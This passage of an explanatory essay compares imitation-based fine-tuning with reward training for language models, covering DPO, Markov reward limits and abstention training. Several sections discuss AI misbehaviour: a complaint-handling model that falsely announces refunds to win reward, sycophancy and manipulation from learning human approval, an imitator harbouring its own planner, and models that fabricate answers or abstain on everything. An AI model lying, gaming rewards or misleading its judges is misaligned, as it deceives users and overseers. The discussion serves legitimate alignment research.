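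Li and colleagues extracted this reward and trained on it. Raw log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total, which favours short answers. To avoid this, they subtracted each token's log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. A token then scores well if the second half of training made it more likely. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for five hours of overtime. The researchers changed a correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit while the neighbouring tokens' rewards changed little.

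They then fine-tuned four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, most of which language models had written, and continued with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reinforcement learning used no new demonstrations or human judgments, yet it consistently improved on SFT in tests of instruction following. SFT had evidently left some of the information in the demonstrations unused. However, the implicit reward measures what demonstrators tend to write, so it can be as high for a common misconception as for a true statement.

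### A controlled comparison

If the matching-classes theorem described real training, online and offline use of the same comparisons would produce equally good models. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 demonstrations. They then used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways:

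- Offline, they trained the model on the comparisons with DPO.
- Online, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one extra layer. The language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new comparison for DPO.

Both routes used the same loss, optimiser and settings, so only the training data differed. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds and had GPT-4o compare the resulting summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones.

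Online training clearly outperformed offline training, although the theorem predicts that they perform equally well. It also improved models already trained with offline DPO, by more than a second pass of offline training did. With smaller fractions of the human data, online training still led by 10 to 12 percentage points. GPT-4o's preferences do not seem to explain the result, because online training also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise.

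The experiment does not contradict the proof, because real training never reaches an exact optimum. But both routes were imperfect in much the same way, so that imperfection does not explain the size of the gap.

### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues object to the idea that a model learns more from feedback on its own answers, arguing that the reward model's labels for those answers contain no new human information. Given the reward model, a developer with unlimited computing power could work out the best language model without sampling from it. Fresh samples are therefore unnecessary in principle, but they may still be useful to a training algorithm with limited computing power.

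The KL penalty is another possible explanation for the gap between online and offline methods. Measuring drift from the reference model requires samples from the current model, which a fixed dataset may not cover, so offline methods might drift without correction. Swamy and colleagues agree that this contributes, but note that adding a properly measured penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap in earlier studies. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference model hardly matters.

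Online training might also pose an easier optimisation problem. Since both routes used the same loss, any such advantage would have to come from the extra data. Redundant data can help, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve even if the original clues already determined the answer. The researchers tested this by adding posts from the SFT dataset to online training, which nearly tripled the number of prompts but barely improved the summaries.

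A fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than language models do. The human comparisons covered summaries from many systems, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online training still improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO, but online training that started from the fine-tuned model only matched offline DPO. The researchers find this unsurprising, since both methods were then learning from the same model's summaries. The result would also be expected if online training's earlier advantage came partly from training on the model's own answers, so the test gives some support to an explanation they reject.

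Finally, reward models might judge unfamiliar answers more accurately. Separate reward models predicted held-out human choices better than the rewards implicit in language models, and those that predicted best also picked the best summaries from large batches. Swamy and colleagues accept this finding but argue that it leaves open why separate reward models generalize better, because both kinds of model began from the same network and learned from the same comparisons.

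### The generation–verification gap

Their own explanation is that a function that judges summaries well can be simpler than one that writes them well, and that neural networks usually need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. *Efficient Interactive Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Swamy (2026), illustrates this with a maze of 100 squares. A reward only has to record which square is the exit, while a policy (a rule for choosing each move) has to record a direction for every square. A few examples of successful and failed routes might be enough to locate the exit, and a computer can then work out every direction without further data. A learner that fits the directions straight from examples needs examples from every part of the maze.

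This is compatible with the theorem. Each reward has a matching policy, but the policy may be complicated even when the reward is simple. A DPO model's token scores are Q-values, which correspond to the directions in the maze, so DPO has to learn the complicated policy from data. RLHF learns the simple reward from data and then computes the policy from it. Swamy describes this as trading data for computation.

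The first stage of RLHF tends to find a simple reward, and the second stage returns a policy that is optimal for it. RLHF therefore searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would reach the same result if a developer could restrict its search in the same way, provided the network can represent the policies involved. They know of no convenient way to restrict the search except to learn a reward first.

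In summarization experiments, reward models much smaller than the language model selected summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size, and larger ones did no better. Making the language model larger did help. These results offer some support for the idea that judging a summary takes a smaller network than writing one.

They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if judging were no simpler than writing, and tried two ways of bringing this about:

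| Test | Why the gap should shrink | Benefit of online training after offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of at most two words | Writing involves almost no planning | About 1 percentage point at most |
| Score based on word overlap with a hidden human summary | Judging requires knowing the hidden summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it | None |

Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible cause. Two-word summaries are so short that there is little to improve and little text for an early mistake to affect. In the overlap test, the reward model had to predict similarity to a text it could not see. If its predictions were poor, training on them would fail regardless of whether judging is easier than writing. A further pass of offline training raised the overlap score slightly, so the models could still improve.

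The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the right policy everywhere. But the lead held steady at 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues reply that 93,000 comparisons may be far too few, which is plausible but leaves this prediction untested. They claim only that they found less evidence against the hypothesis than against its rivals.

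A simple standard of correctness can also help a learner that sees only demonstrations and never receives a reward. Joshi and colleagues compare two assumptions such a learner might make. The first is that the demonstrator follows one of a limited list of policies, and the second is that one of a limited list of rules determines which answers are correct. The second is weaker when the demonstrator is always right. For example, if every question has two correct answers, a single rule is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators, who can mix the two answers in any proportion. The paper's method relies only on the weaker assumption. It discards candidate rules that the demonstrations contradict, and the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on how many correct answers a question has.

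It is unclear for how many kinds of task judging is simpler than writing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models are reliably better at verifying facts than at generating them, but only within a certain range of exposure to a fact during training. It also cites work on other kinds of task in which models generate better than they verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on grades from another language model. Training a judge of the same size to grade better brought no improvement over prompting it to grade, but training a 32-billion-parameter judge did. Small judges were apparently not good enough for this mathematics, although they were for Reddit summaries.

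### Practising on one's own outputs

An older explanation for the value of reinforcement learning is that it lets a learner practise recovering from its own mistakes. Demonstrations of good driving show a car in the middle of the road. If a model trained only on these demonstrations drifts towards the verge, it is in a situation they did not cover and may drift further.

Suppose the car makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step. If it never gets back on the road, it spends an average of 4.8 of its first 100 steps off the road, and 18.6 of its first 200, so doubling the journey roughly quadruples the time off the road. If the car corrects each mistake at the next step, the averages are about 0.1 and 0.2. With an error rate of ε and a journey of T steps, the average number of steps off the road grows in proportion to εT² if the car never recovers, and εT if it recovers at the next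 step. Swamy proves that quadratic growth can occur, using an example in which the demonstrator never makes a mistake and the learner can never recover from one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys methods that use practice to limit such errors. Practice is easy for language models because each choice has an exactly known effect, which is to add the chosen token to the end of the text. But Swamy and colleagues doubt that recovering from mistakes explains much of the benefit, since a language model normally cannot delete what it has written. For example, a two-word summary with a bad first word stays bad. The objection is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, because they can notice a mistake and correct it in the text that follows, and practice could teach them to do this.

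Nor does copying always lead to quadratic damage. The classical argument fixes an error rate per step and then lets the journey grow longer. The SFT loss adds up the losses of all the tokens, so it measures how well the model reproduces whole answers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) uses this to prove a guarantee for demonstrators who always respond to the same situation in the same way. With n demonstrations and M candidate models, one of which matches the demonstrator, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

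squared distance between the two distributions of whole answers ≤ 2 × log(M / δ) / n

The distance here is the Hellinger distance, whose square ranges from 0 to 2. For a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.003. It does not depend explicitly on the length of the answers. If a failed answer does at most T damage, the expected damage grows in proportion to T rather than T². The guarantee fails if no candidate can match the demonstrator, as when a small model is trained to copy an expert whose reasoning it cannot reproduce.

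The origin of the training examples still seems to matter. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on similar answers, but training the small model on their grades did not improve it. The judge that did help was trained on the small model's own answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, argues that online preference training exposes ranking errors that a fixed dataset can hide, but adds that such training is still limited by what the model writes.

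Practice can, however, use demonstrations instead of rewards. A driving instructor can let the learner drift and then demonstrate how to steer back. A mathematician can take a model's half-finished, mistaken proof and write a good continuation. These demonstrations start where the learner goes wrong instead of where an expert would normally be. Providing them may take far more work than grading, since someone has to repair each mistake and not just notice it.

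### Expressing a goal and learning it

For any goal that can be specified in KL-penalised reward training, some distribution of demonstrations would give SFT the same optimum. The advantage of rewards may therefore be that they make goals easier for a model to learn, rather than that they let a developer express more goals. That difference can still determine which method a company with a limited budget chooses.

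Swamy recommends using scarce human judgments for learning to verify wherever verifying is simpler than generating, and expects online training to have a larger advantage on longer tasks, such as those of robots and software agents. A larger advantage there would not establish why rewards help, because longer tasks also give a model more chances to compound its own mistakes. A better test would use a reward model known to be accurate and vary the difficulty of judging while keeping task length fixed.

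## The case that rewards leave out what demonstrations carry

The exact match between rewards and distributions of answers depends on the KL penalty. Without it, some goals have no matching reward, even though anyone could collect demonstrations of them. AI safety researchers have the more practical worry that people at work follow many rules nobody would think to write into a reward, while examples of their work reflect those rules.

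### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start by asking what a task is. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and its policy fixes one action for each state. A Markov reward gives a number to each action in each state, regardless of how the agent got there. The agent tries to collect the highest total, with later rewards counting for less. A designer might then mean any of three things by a task:

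- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must give all of them the same total, and every other policy a lower one. In a laxer version the acceptable policies may differ, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- **A ranking of policies.** The designer can mark some as great, some as merely good and some as ones to avoid, and leave other pairs unranked.
- **A ranking of trajectories**, which are sequences of states and actions. An example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a subgoal in under twenty.

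For each kind, the paper proves that some tasks have no Markov reward. Such tasks are not rare. The researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller version shows what goes wrong. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and may turn left at both or right at both, but may not mix. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right at the first junction, and c and d those at the second. Then

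LL + RR = (a + c) + (b + d) = (a + d) + (b + c) = LR + RL

The two acceptable routes (LL and RR) have the same combined reward as the two forbidden ones (LR and RL), so they cannot both have a higher reward than either forbidden route. If LL and RR are both optimal, LR and RL are optimal too.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a set of policies is the complete set of optima for some Markov reward exactly when it can be defined by listing the allowed actions in each state and permitting every combination of them. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others then makes exactly those policies optimal. Any single deterministic policy meets this condition. "Always go in the same direction" does not, because the action allowed at one junction depends on the choice at the other.

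Their other example is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A player who randomises earns the average of the rewards for the three moves, which equals the highest reward only if all three are equal. Whenever mixing is optimal, then, playing rock every time is just as good. A human opponent would soon punish a player who always chose rock, but the punishment depends on earlier rounds, which a Markov reward cannot take into account unless the state records them.

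### From robots to text

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so it includes the history, which removes the first problem. A company that accepts British or American spelling, but not a mixture, can base the reward on the finished answer and deduct points for mixing.

Skalse and Abate consider a designer who prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function, such as a square root, to the total reward. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that in general no Markov reward can reproduce this caution, provided later rewards are not discounted too steeply. The exception is tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state. Text is such a tree, since only one sequence of tokens produces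 a given text, so a developer can take the square root of the final score.

The rock, paper and scissors problem remains, because it concerns proportions across separate answers. Suppose a publisher wants half of its generated stories to be about girls. If the reward scores one story at a time, no scoring rule makes an even split the only optimum. But if half of the stories in a demonstration dataset are about girls, a model at the SFT optimum will write about girls half the time.

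Limits on how often something may happen run into the same difficulty. Suppose a medical chatbot can answer a question boldly, with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a 2% chance of harm, or cautiously, with a helpfulness of 0.5 and no harm. The developer will accept harm in at most 1% of answers. The best permitted policy is to be bold half the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.7. Now try to express this as

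reward = helpfulness − λ × chance of harm

If λ is below 20, the best policy is always to be bold, and if it is above 20, always to be cautious. At exactly 20, both kinds of answer score 0.5, so every mixture is optimal, including always being bold, which causes twice the permitted harm. Skalse and Abate prove the stronger result that, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward ranks all policies in the order preferred by a designer who wants to maximise one quantity while keeping another above a threshold.

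The limit comes from scoring answers one at a time, so a developer who knows which proportion matters can avoid it by scoring answers in groups. Suppose the publisher's model writes two stories independently, and the pair earns a reward of 1 if exactly one is about a girl and 0 otherwise. If each story is about a girl with probability q, the average reward is 2q(1 − q), which has its only maximum at q = ½.

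### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, the reward-tilted distribution is the only optimum, so mixing optimal answers no longer gives another. A suitable reward can then produce any proportions among answers that the reference model might give, as the two-way translation between rewards and distributions implies. Suppose the reference model plays rock half the time and scissors a fifth of the time. The reward β × log(⅓ / ref) makes all three moves equally likely, and the third column shows its values for β = 1.

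| Move | Reference model | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Same reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 | −0.41 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Paper | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Scissors | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Scissors gets the highest reward only because the reference model chooses it least often, not because it is the best move. The reward stops working if the developer changes β or starts from another reference model, as the last column shows. To write this reward, the developer has to know how often the reference model gives each kind of answer to each prompt, whereas a dataset with equal numbers of the three moves requires no such knowledge. The penalty also doesn't help a developer who sets β to zero, as some recent recipes for tool-using models do.

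Rewards can also leave out requirements about what an agent could do, as opposed to what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that an agent always be able to return to its starting state. An assistant that reorganises a company's files might similarly have to keep every change reversible. A reward can express this requirement for any one environment that the designer fully understands, for example by penalising each state from which the agent can't return. But no ordinary reward expresses it in every environment, since the same action may be reversible on one system and permanent on another. Even with a KL penalty, the designer still has to know which actions are reversible on which systems. Demonstrations don't fully specify this requirement either, but a careful administrator who makes a backup before each deletion at least shows the habit of keeping changes reversible.

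### Rules that nobody writes down

In a last experiment by Abel and colleagues, a reward can express the goal, but it isn't the obvious one. A robot crosses a small grid towards a flag and has to avoid a fire, and about a third of its moves slip sideways. The usual reward is +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire. The researchers wanted extreme caution: next to the fire, the robot should steer so that no slip could carry it in, even if that meant it made progress only by slipping. The robot soon learned an acceptable policy with a reward that their algorithm constructed for this purpose, but it ended slightly short of one with the usual reward, which penalized the fire without specifying how much caution was worth.

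Outside such a grid, a designer has far more to specify. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, call explicit objectives fragile because people usually leave out things they care about. These omissions are greatest when the reward is sparse and distant. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a far-off point. The reward doesn't require walking, so the robot might crawl, or exploit a flaw in the physics simulation to catapult itself forward. A robot trained to reproduce recordings of people walking has much less freedom, and it will walk if training succeeds. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes a case in text, where a language model trained to write positively steered its writing to a wedding party. Weddings are cheerful, and the reward did not require a sensible continuation.

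Demonstrations can carry rules that a reward leaves out, because the person who produced them was already following those rules. For example, if an online shop trains a model to handle complaints and rewards it whenever a customer stops writing, the model can earn the reward by announcing a refund that nobody has sent. The shop's staff don't do this, and they wouldn't think to list it as something to avoid. The textbook chapter *Learning from imitation*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, explains that safety researchers favour imitation over direct reinforcement because they want the model to reach the objective in the way the expert intends. A commenter on the blog post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* extends the argument to highly capable systems, suggesting that copies of people might pursue plans as effectively as people do, but not ruthlessly, because they would have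 copied human social instincts too.

Demonstrations convey such a rule as a low probability of breaking it, not as a prohibition. As with the drug doses, good examples cannot show which other replies are forbidden. A model that imitates the staff successfully will lie about refunds as rarely as they do, but it may lie more often in conversations unlike any they had.

Suppose the staff would tell the refund lie in one conversation in 100,000, and the lie always earns the highest reward. The harder a developer selects for reward, the more often the model will tell the lie. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses best-of-N applied to a model of a good human. One draw gives what a good human would do, and each further draw trades some safety for capability. In the shop, the best of 100 draws is the lie at most 100 times in 100,000, or 0.1% of the time. KL-penalised training has no such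 fixed cap. With β = 1 and a reward 10 points above that of every other reply, the lie's share rises to about 18%.

In *Take 13* (2022), Charlie Steiner prefers a method that stays closer to imitation. The developer collects human ratings of texts, puts each rating in front of its text, and trains the model to predict the result. Given a high rating, the model then imitates highly rated text. If 5% of the shop's conversations have the top rating, conditioning on that rating can make the lie at most 20 times as common. Steiner recommends the method for current language models but thinks the choice is less clear for agents that act in the physical world.

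### Data and rewards matter more than the label

The walking example compares two extremes, but there are many cases between them. A developer can write a reward that reproduces SFT. Suppose a model gets a reward only when it repeats a demonstration word for word, and the reward is 1/p, where p is its current probability of doing so. When p is 0.01, one attempt in a hundred receives a reward of 100 and the others receive nothing. On average, the resulting update is exactly the SFT update for that demonstration, so the procedure is no less safe than imitation even though it is called reinforcement learning.

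A reward given only for reaching a distant point teaches a robot almost nothing on its own, because a robot moving at random almost never gets there. Developers have to add intermediate rewards or start with a model that is already competent, and both restrict the method. Language models usually start reward training after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so most of their behavior before the first reward was learned by imitation.

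The argument about unstated norms is strongest against rewards for outcomes alone, which include many verifiable rewards, and weaker against RLHF. A program that checks only whether the customer stopped writing will miss the false refund, but a person who reads the whole conversation may notice it and give a lower rating. Human comparisons can also convey unwritten standards, such as the elegance of the backflip, which nobody had defined.

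Paul Christiano, who was first author on the backflip paper, defends human evaluation on similar lines in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. He contrasts this with writing human values down formally. He grants that consequences are hard to evaluate and that some bad actions look fine. But he thinks RLHF is probably no less safe than imitation when the two produce equally useful models, though he says the question is complicated and he is uncertain. He suspects that the differences are small and that only experiments can settle the question.

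The comparison depends heavily on the models being equally useful. A company that gives up reward training may need a more capable model to do the same work, and greater capability brings its own dangers. In 2023, giving up reward training may have made models only slightly less useful. Christiano wrote that year that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, and in a comment he guessed that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues alone. His post predates the wide use of verifiable rewards, so it is weak evidence about models trained for long periods on outcomes.

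### What else imitation copies

A model that copies people also copies their mistakes, including ones it could have avoided. CeSIA points out that a model may find patterns its demonstrator missed, and that training it to imitate the demonstrator pushes it to ignore those patterns and perform at the human level. The shop's model would misread a customs rule as often as the staff do, even if the correct rule appeared many times in its pretraining data.

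People may also behave badly in situations they rarely meet. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, video and audio, record what they type, and train a model to act as the group would. Developers could then run many copies of the model at much faster than human speed. The post suggests choosing happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. One reply was that even such people might be unsafe in unusual circumstances, in which case their imitations would be too. Thousands of fast copies with influence over the world would face circumstances that no one in the house had met.

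David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) raises a different concern. People often make decisions by planning, and a flexible model that favours simple explanations should imitate those decisions by approximating the process behind them. It would then contain a planner, which might pursue goals that its developers did not choose. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) examines six arguments, including this one, that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction, and concludes that all of them are mistaken. One reason to agree is that predicting a person's next action accurately is a short-term goal, which gives a planner little reason to seek lasting control. Neither side has tested its claim on an imitator this advanced.

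Kumar and Garrabrant accept that aspects of human thinking may carry a great deal of information about human preferences, in a form that is hard to separate out, but they see that information as dangerous. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and experts find the design convincing. Their approval is good evidence that the design is sound if the system knows little about people, but weaker evidence if it has a detailed model of human judgment, because it may have found a design that only looks sound. A flawed but attractive plan may be easier to produce than a good one. The same knowledge would also help a faulty system manipulate people. This warning applies as much to rewards learned from human approval as to imitation, since both teach a model about people. Rewarding approval also gives the model a direct incentive to please the judge, which can produce sycophancy.

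People also break some of their own rules. Most of the shop's staff would agree that the tenth angry message deserves the same patience as the first, but by the tenth many of them are curt. A model trained on demonstrations from a long shift learns the curtness along with the honesty. If the same staff compare replies the next morning, they will probably prefer the patient one, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn a norm that they break in their own conversations. The shop could instead have them rewrite the curt replies and use those as demonstrations. That works as long as they can write what they would approve of, which is easy for a polite email and was impossible for the backflip.

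## Can demonstrations teach a model to admit what it does not know?

The shop's staff can see what is wrong with a curt reply and rewrite it, but people who write answers to factual questions cannot see whether the model knows the facts. The model should state the facts if it knows them; otherwise, "I don't know" is better than a guess. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that this is why language models need reward-based training. Goldberg set out the argument in more detail and considers it stronger than the arguments from diversity and from wrong answers, because it "provably holds".

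### Why copying correct answers teaches guessing

The argument applies to questions that a model must answer from memory, not to requests to summarise a text or write a story. Suppose a demonstrator writes correct answers to a thousand such questions. When the model already knows an answer, training on it teaches the model to state what it knows. When it doesn't, the model may memorise the new fact, which does no harm but helps little with other questions. Or it may learn a general habit of giving a plausible answer whether or not it knows the correct one. The demonstrator cannot leave out the questions that teach this habit without knowing which ones they are.

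The habit of guessing comes from the SFT loss. Suppose visitors ask a museum's model where minor painters were born, and for a certain group of painters its first candidate is right 60% of the time and its second 40%. The demonstrations always name the right town, so the model minimises its expected loss by giving the two candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and "I don't know" a probability of zero. Moving a fifth of each candidate's probability to "I don't know" would add −log 0.8, or about 0.22, to the loss. At the optimum, the model names a town every time and is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Visitors can see its uncertainty only if they ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers.

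Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *KARL*. They fine-tuned two open models on correct answers to 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches. With only a prompt to abstain if unsure, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5% of test questions. After fine-tuning, it never abstained. Its share of right answers rose from 23% to 30%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 45% to 70%. Llama 3.1 8B, which had abstained on 6% of the questions, also stopped abstaining.

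However, reward training had the same effect on abstention when a correct answer earned 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", earned 0. Any training in which "I don't know" never does better than a guess will encourage guessing, including training on demonstrations of correct answers.

Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that Schulman had in mind light fine-tuning, which leaves the model's stored knowledge alone. They argued that training the whole network would add the missing fact, just as pretraining would. That may be true for facts in the demonstrations, but the museum's visitors will ask about other painters too. In addition, *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning, with a possible increase in made-up answers.

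Goldberg applies the same reasoning to developers who train a model on a stronger model's answers. The two models know different facts, so the weaker model learns to make up answers that only the stronger one knew. It also learns to abstain whenever the stronger model didn't know the answer, even on questions it could have answered itself.

### How a reward sets the threshold for answering

A reward can depend on whether the model's own answer was right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected reward for answering is

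q − c × (1 − q)

which is greater than zero when

q > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 3, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%, and with c = 9, only when that chance is above 90%. With c = 0, as in the reward that removed abstention from Gao and colleagues' models, even a wild guess is worth making. The developer chooses c and never needs to know q for any particular question.

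Changing the reward for abstaining also moves the threshold. If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining earns a, the model should answer when q > (1 + a) / 2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with different values of a on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to each question's four options.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
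|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the formula's prediction. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 0.25 abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Abstention then rises with the threshold. Granite's last row doesn't fit the formula. When abstaining earned 0, Granite answered 21 of every hundred questions and got 15 of them right, or 71%. That is above the last row's threshold of 0.65, so those questions as a group were still worth answering, but Granite answered none. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but this one is too large to be noise.

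### The InstructGPT result

A well-known 2022 result, from a paper Schulman co-wrote, seems to contradict his argument. Although people preferred the answers of InstructGPT's final, reward-trained version, it made things up more often than the SFT model it started from. A commenter on Goldberg's post cited this result and called the case against SFT unconvincing. Another replied that the published chart pools models of different sizes, and that SFT has the advantage only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin.

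The result is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument than it looks. Ouyang and colleagues measured made-up information on tasks such as summarization, where the user supplies the text, while Schulman's argument is about answers from memory. Their reward also came from people's comparisons of answers rather than from the formula, and a person who cannot check a fact may prefer a confident error to an honest "I don't know". The result does count against the broader claim, common in 2023, that RLHF reduces fabrication simply because it is reinforcement learning.

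### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

Demonstrations have the best chance of teaching this if the developer finds out what the model knows before writing them. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a widely used way of doing so. As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, the developer first finds the questions that the model cannot answer correctly, then makes "I don't know" the target answer for those questions and fine-tunes as usual. In *R-Tuning*'s experiments, with models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, the trained models were much more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered every question.

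The method also works to some extent on questions unlike ordinary trivia. *TIAR* (2026) tested an R-Tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several kinds of question that call for abstention. The model abstained on 96% of questions whose answers nobody knows, but on only 46% of those with a false premise.

R-Tuning's training data look like demonstrations, but their content comes from grading the model. Someone collects the model's answers and compares each one with the truth, and an "I don't know" label marks a question the model got wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining a "known" question as one that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Some variants ask the same question several times and relabel it if the answers disagree. This requires no answer key, but the model still has to be tested, and the method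 can miss questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

R-Tuning therefore counts as evaluation rather than demonstration, although it uses a supervised loss. Goldberg's argument holds for demonstrators who cannot inspect the model, so it does not show that SFT cannot teach abstention.

If a developer grades enough attempts per question, SFT can even have the same optimum as the reward. To reproduce c = 3, the developer could ask each question twenty times and write "I don't know" unless the model is right more than fifteen times. One attempt per question is not enough, because 30% of the questions that the model gets right 70% of the time would then be labeled "I don't know". If the model cannot tell these questions apart, the SFT optimum is to abstain on 30% of them, whereas the optimum for c = 1 is to answer them all.

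The labels also go out of date during training, because they describe the model as it was before. Labels made for one model are wrong for another. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that this kind of fine-tuning can leave models too cautious or still too likely to make things up.

### Relabelling compared with rewards

Gao and colleagues compared R-Tuning with several rewards on the same questions. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The last two columns give each model's score under the reward from the formula, in points per 100 questions. A model that always abstained would score 0.

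| Training | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | 40.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | −20 | −140 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 6 | −30 |
| Reward: right 1, otherwise 0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 13 | −75 |
| Reward: right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23 | 0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26 | −7 |

R-Tuning removed more than two thirds of SFT's wrong answers, but also many of its right ones. The model trained with a reward that penalizes wrong answers was right more often and wrong less often than R-Tuning's. KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, has the best score at c = 1, but a hospital that considered errors three times as bad would do better with the simpler reward.

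The advantage over R-Tuning was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B. At c = 1, R-Tuning scored 6, the simpler reward scored 7, and KARL scored only 2. The model abstained on 87% of the questions after R-Tuning and on 83% after training with the simpler reward. R-Tuning also transferred badly to other tests. The original Llama model answered 82% of multiple-choice science questions correctly, but the R-Tuned version abstained on 88% of them.

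Rewards can also cause too much abstention. Gao and colleagues trace this to the way GRPO compares answers within a group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a group has seven wrong answers, each rewarded −1, and one abstention, rewarded 0. The abstention's advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so training strongly favours "I don't know". Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if abstaining earned −0.5. Once the model abstains every time, all rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. This happened in the early steps of one of their runs, which used a small batch size. The same mechanism may explain Granite's refusal to answer any medical question.

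KARL avoids this problem by rewarding abstention only when no answer in the group is correct. If any answer is correct, abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer. During the first stage of training, half of the questions use the plain reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, so that the model learns to answer what it can before it learns to abstain. Under the abstention rule, however, if a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, eight answers have an 83% chance of including a correct one, so the reward will usually penalize abstention even though the model is usually wrong. Training with KARL's reward is therefore more stable, but the reward no longer specifies the threshold c / (1 + c).

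Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which the models also received five Wikipedia passages with each question. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their published results on three question sets, scored at c = 1, average 14 points with R-Tuning and 22 with the simple reward of 1, 0 and −1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages are 13 and 15. Rewards did better in both studies, but the margin varies a great deal between models.

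### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions are unanswerable regardless of what the model knows. For example, a mathematics problem may ask for x² + y without defining y. A demonstrator can see that such a question is unanswerable, so Schulman's argument does not apply and demonstrations should work.

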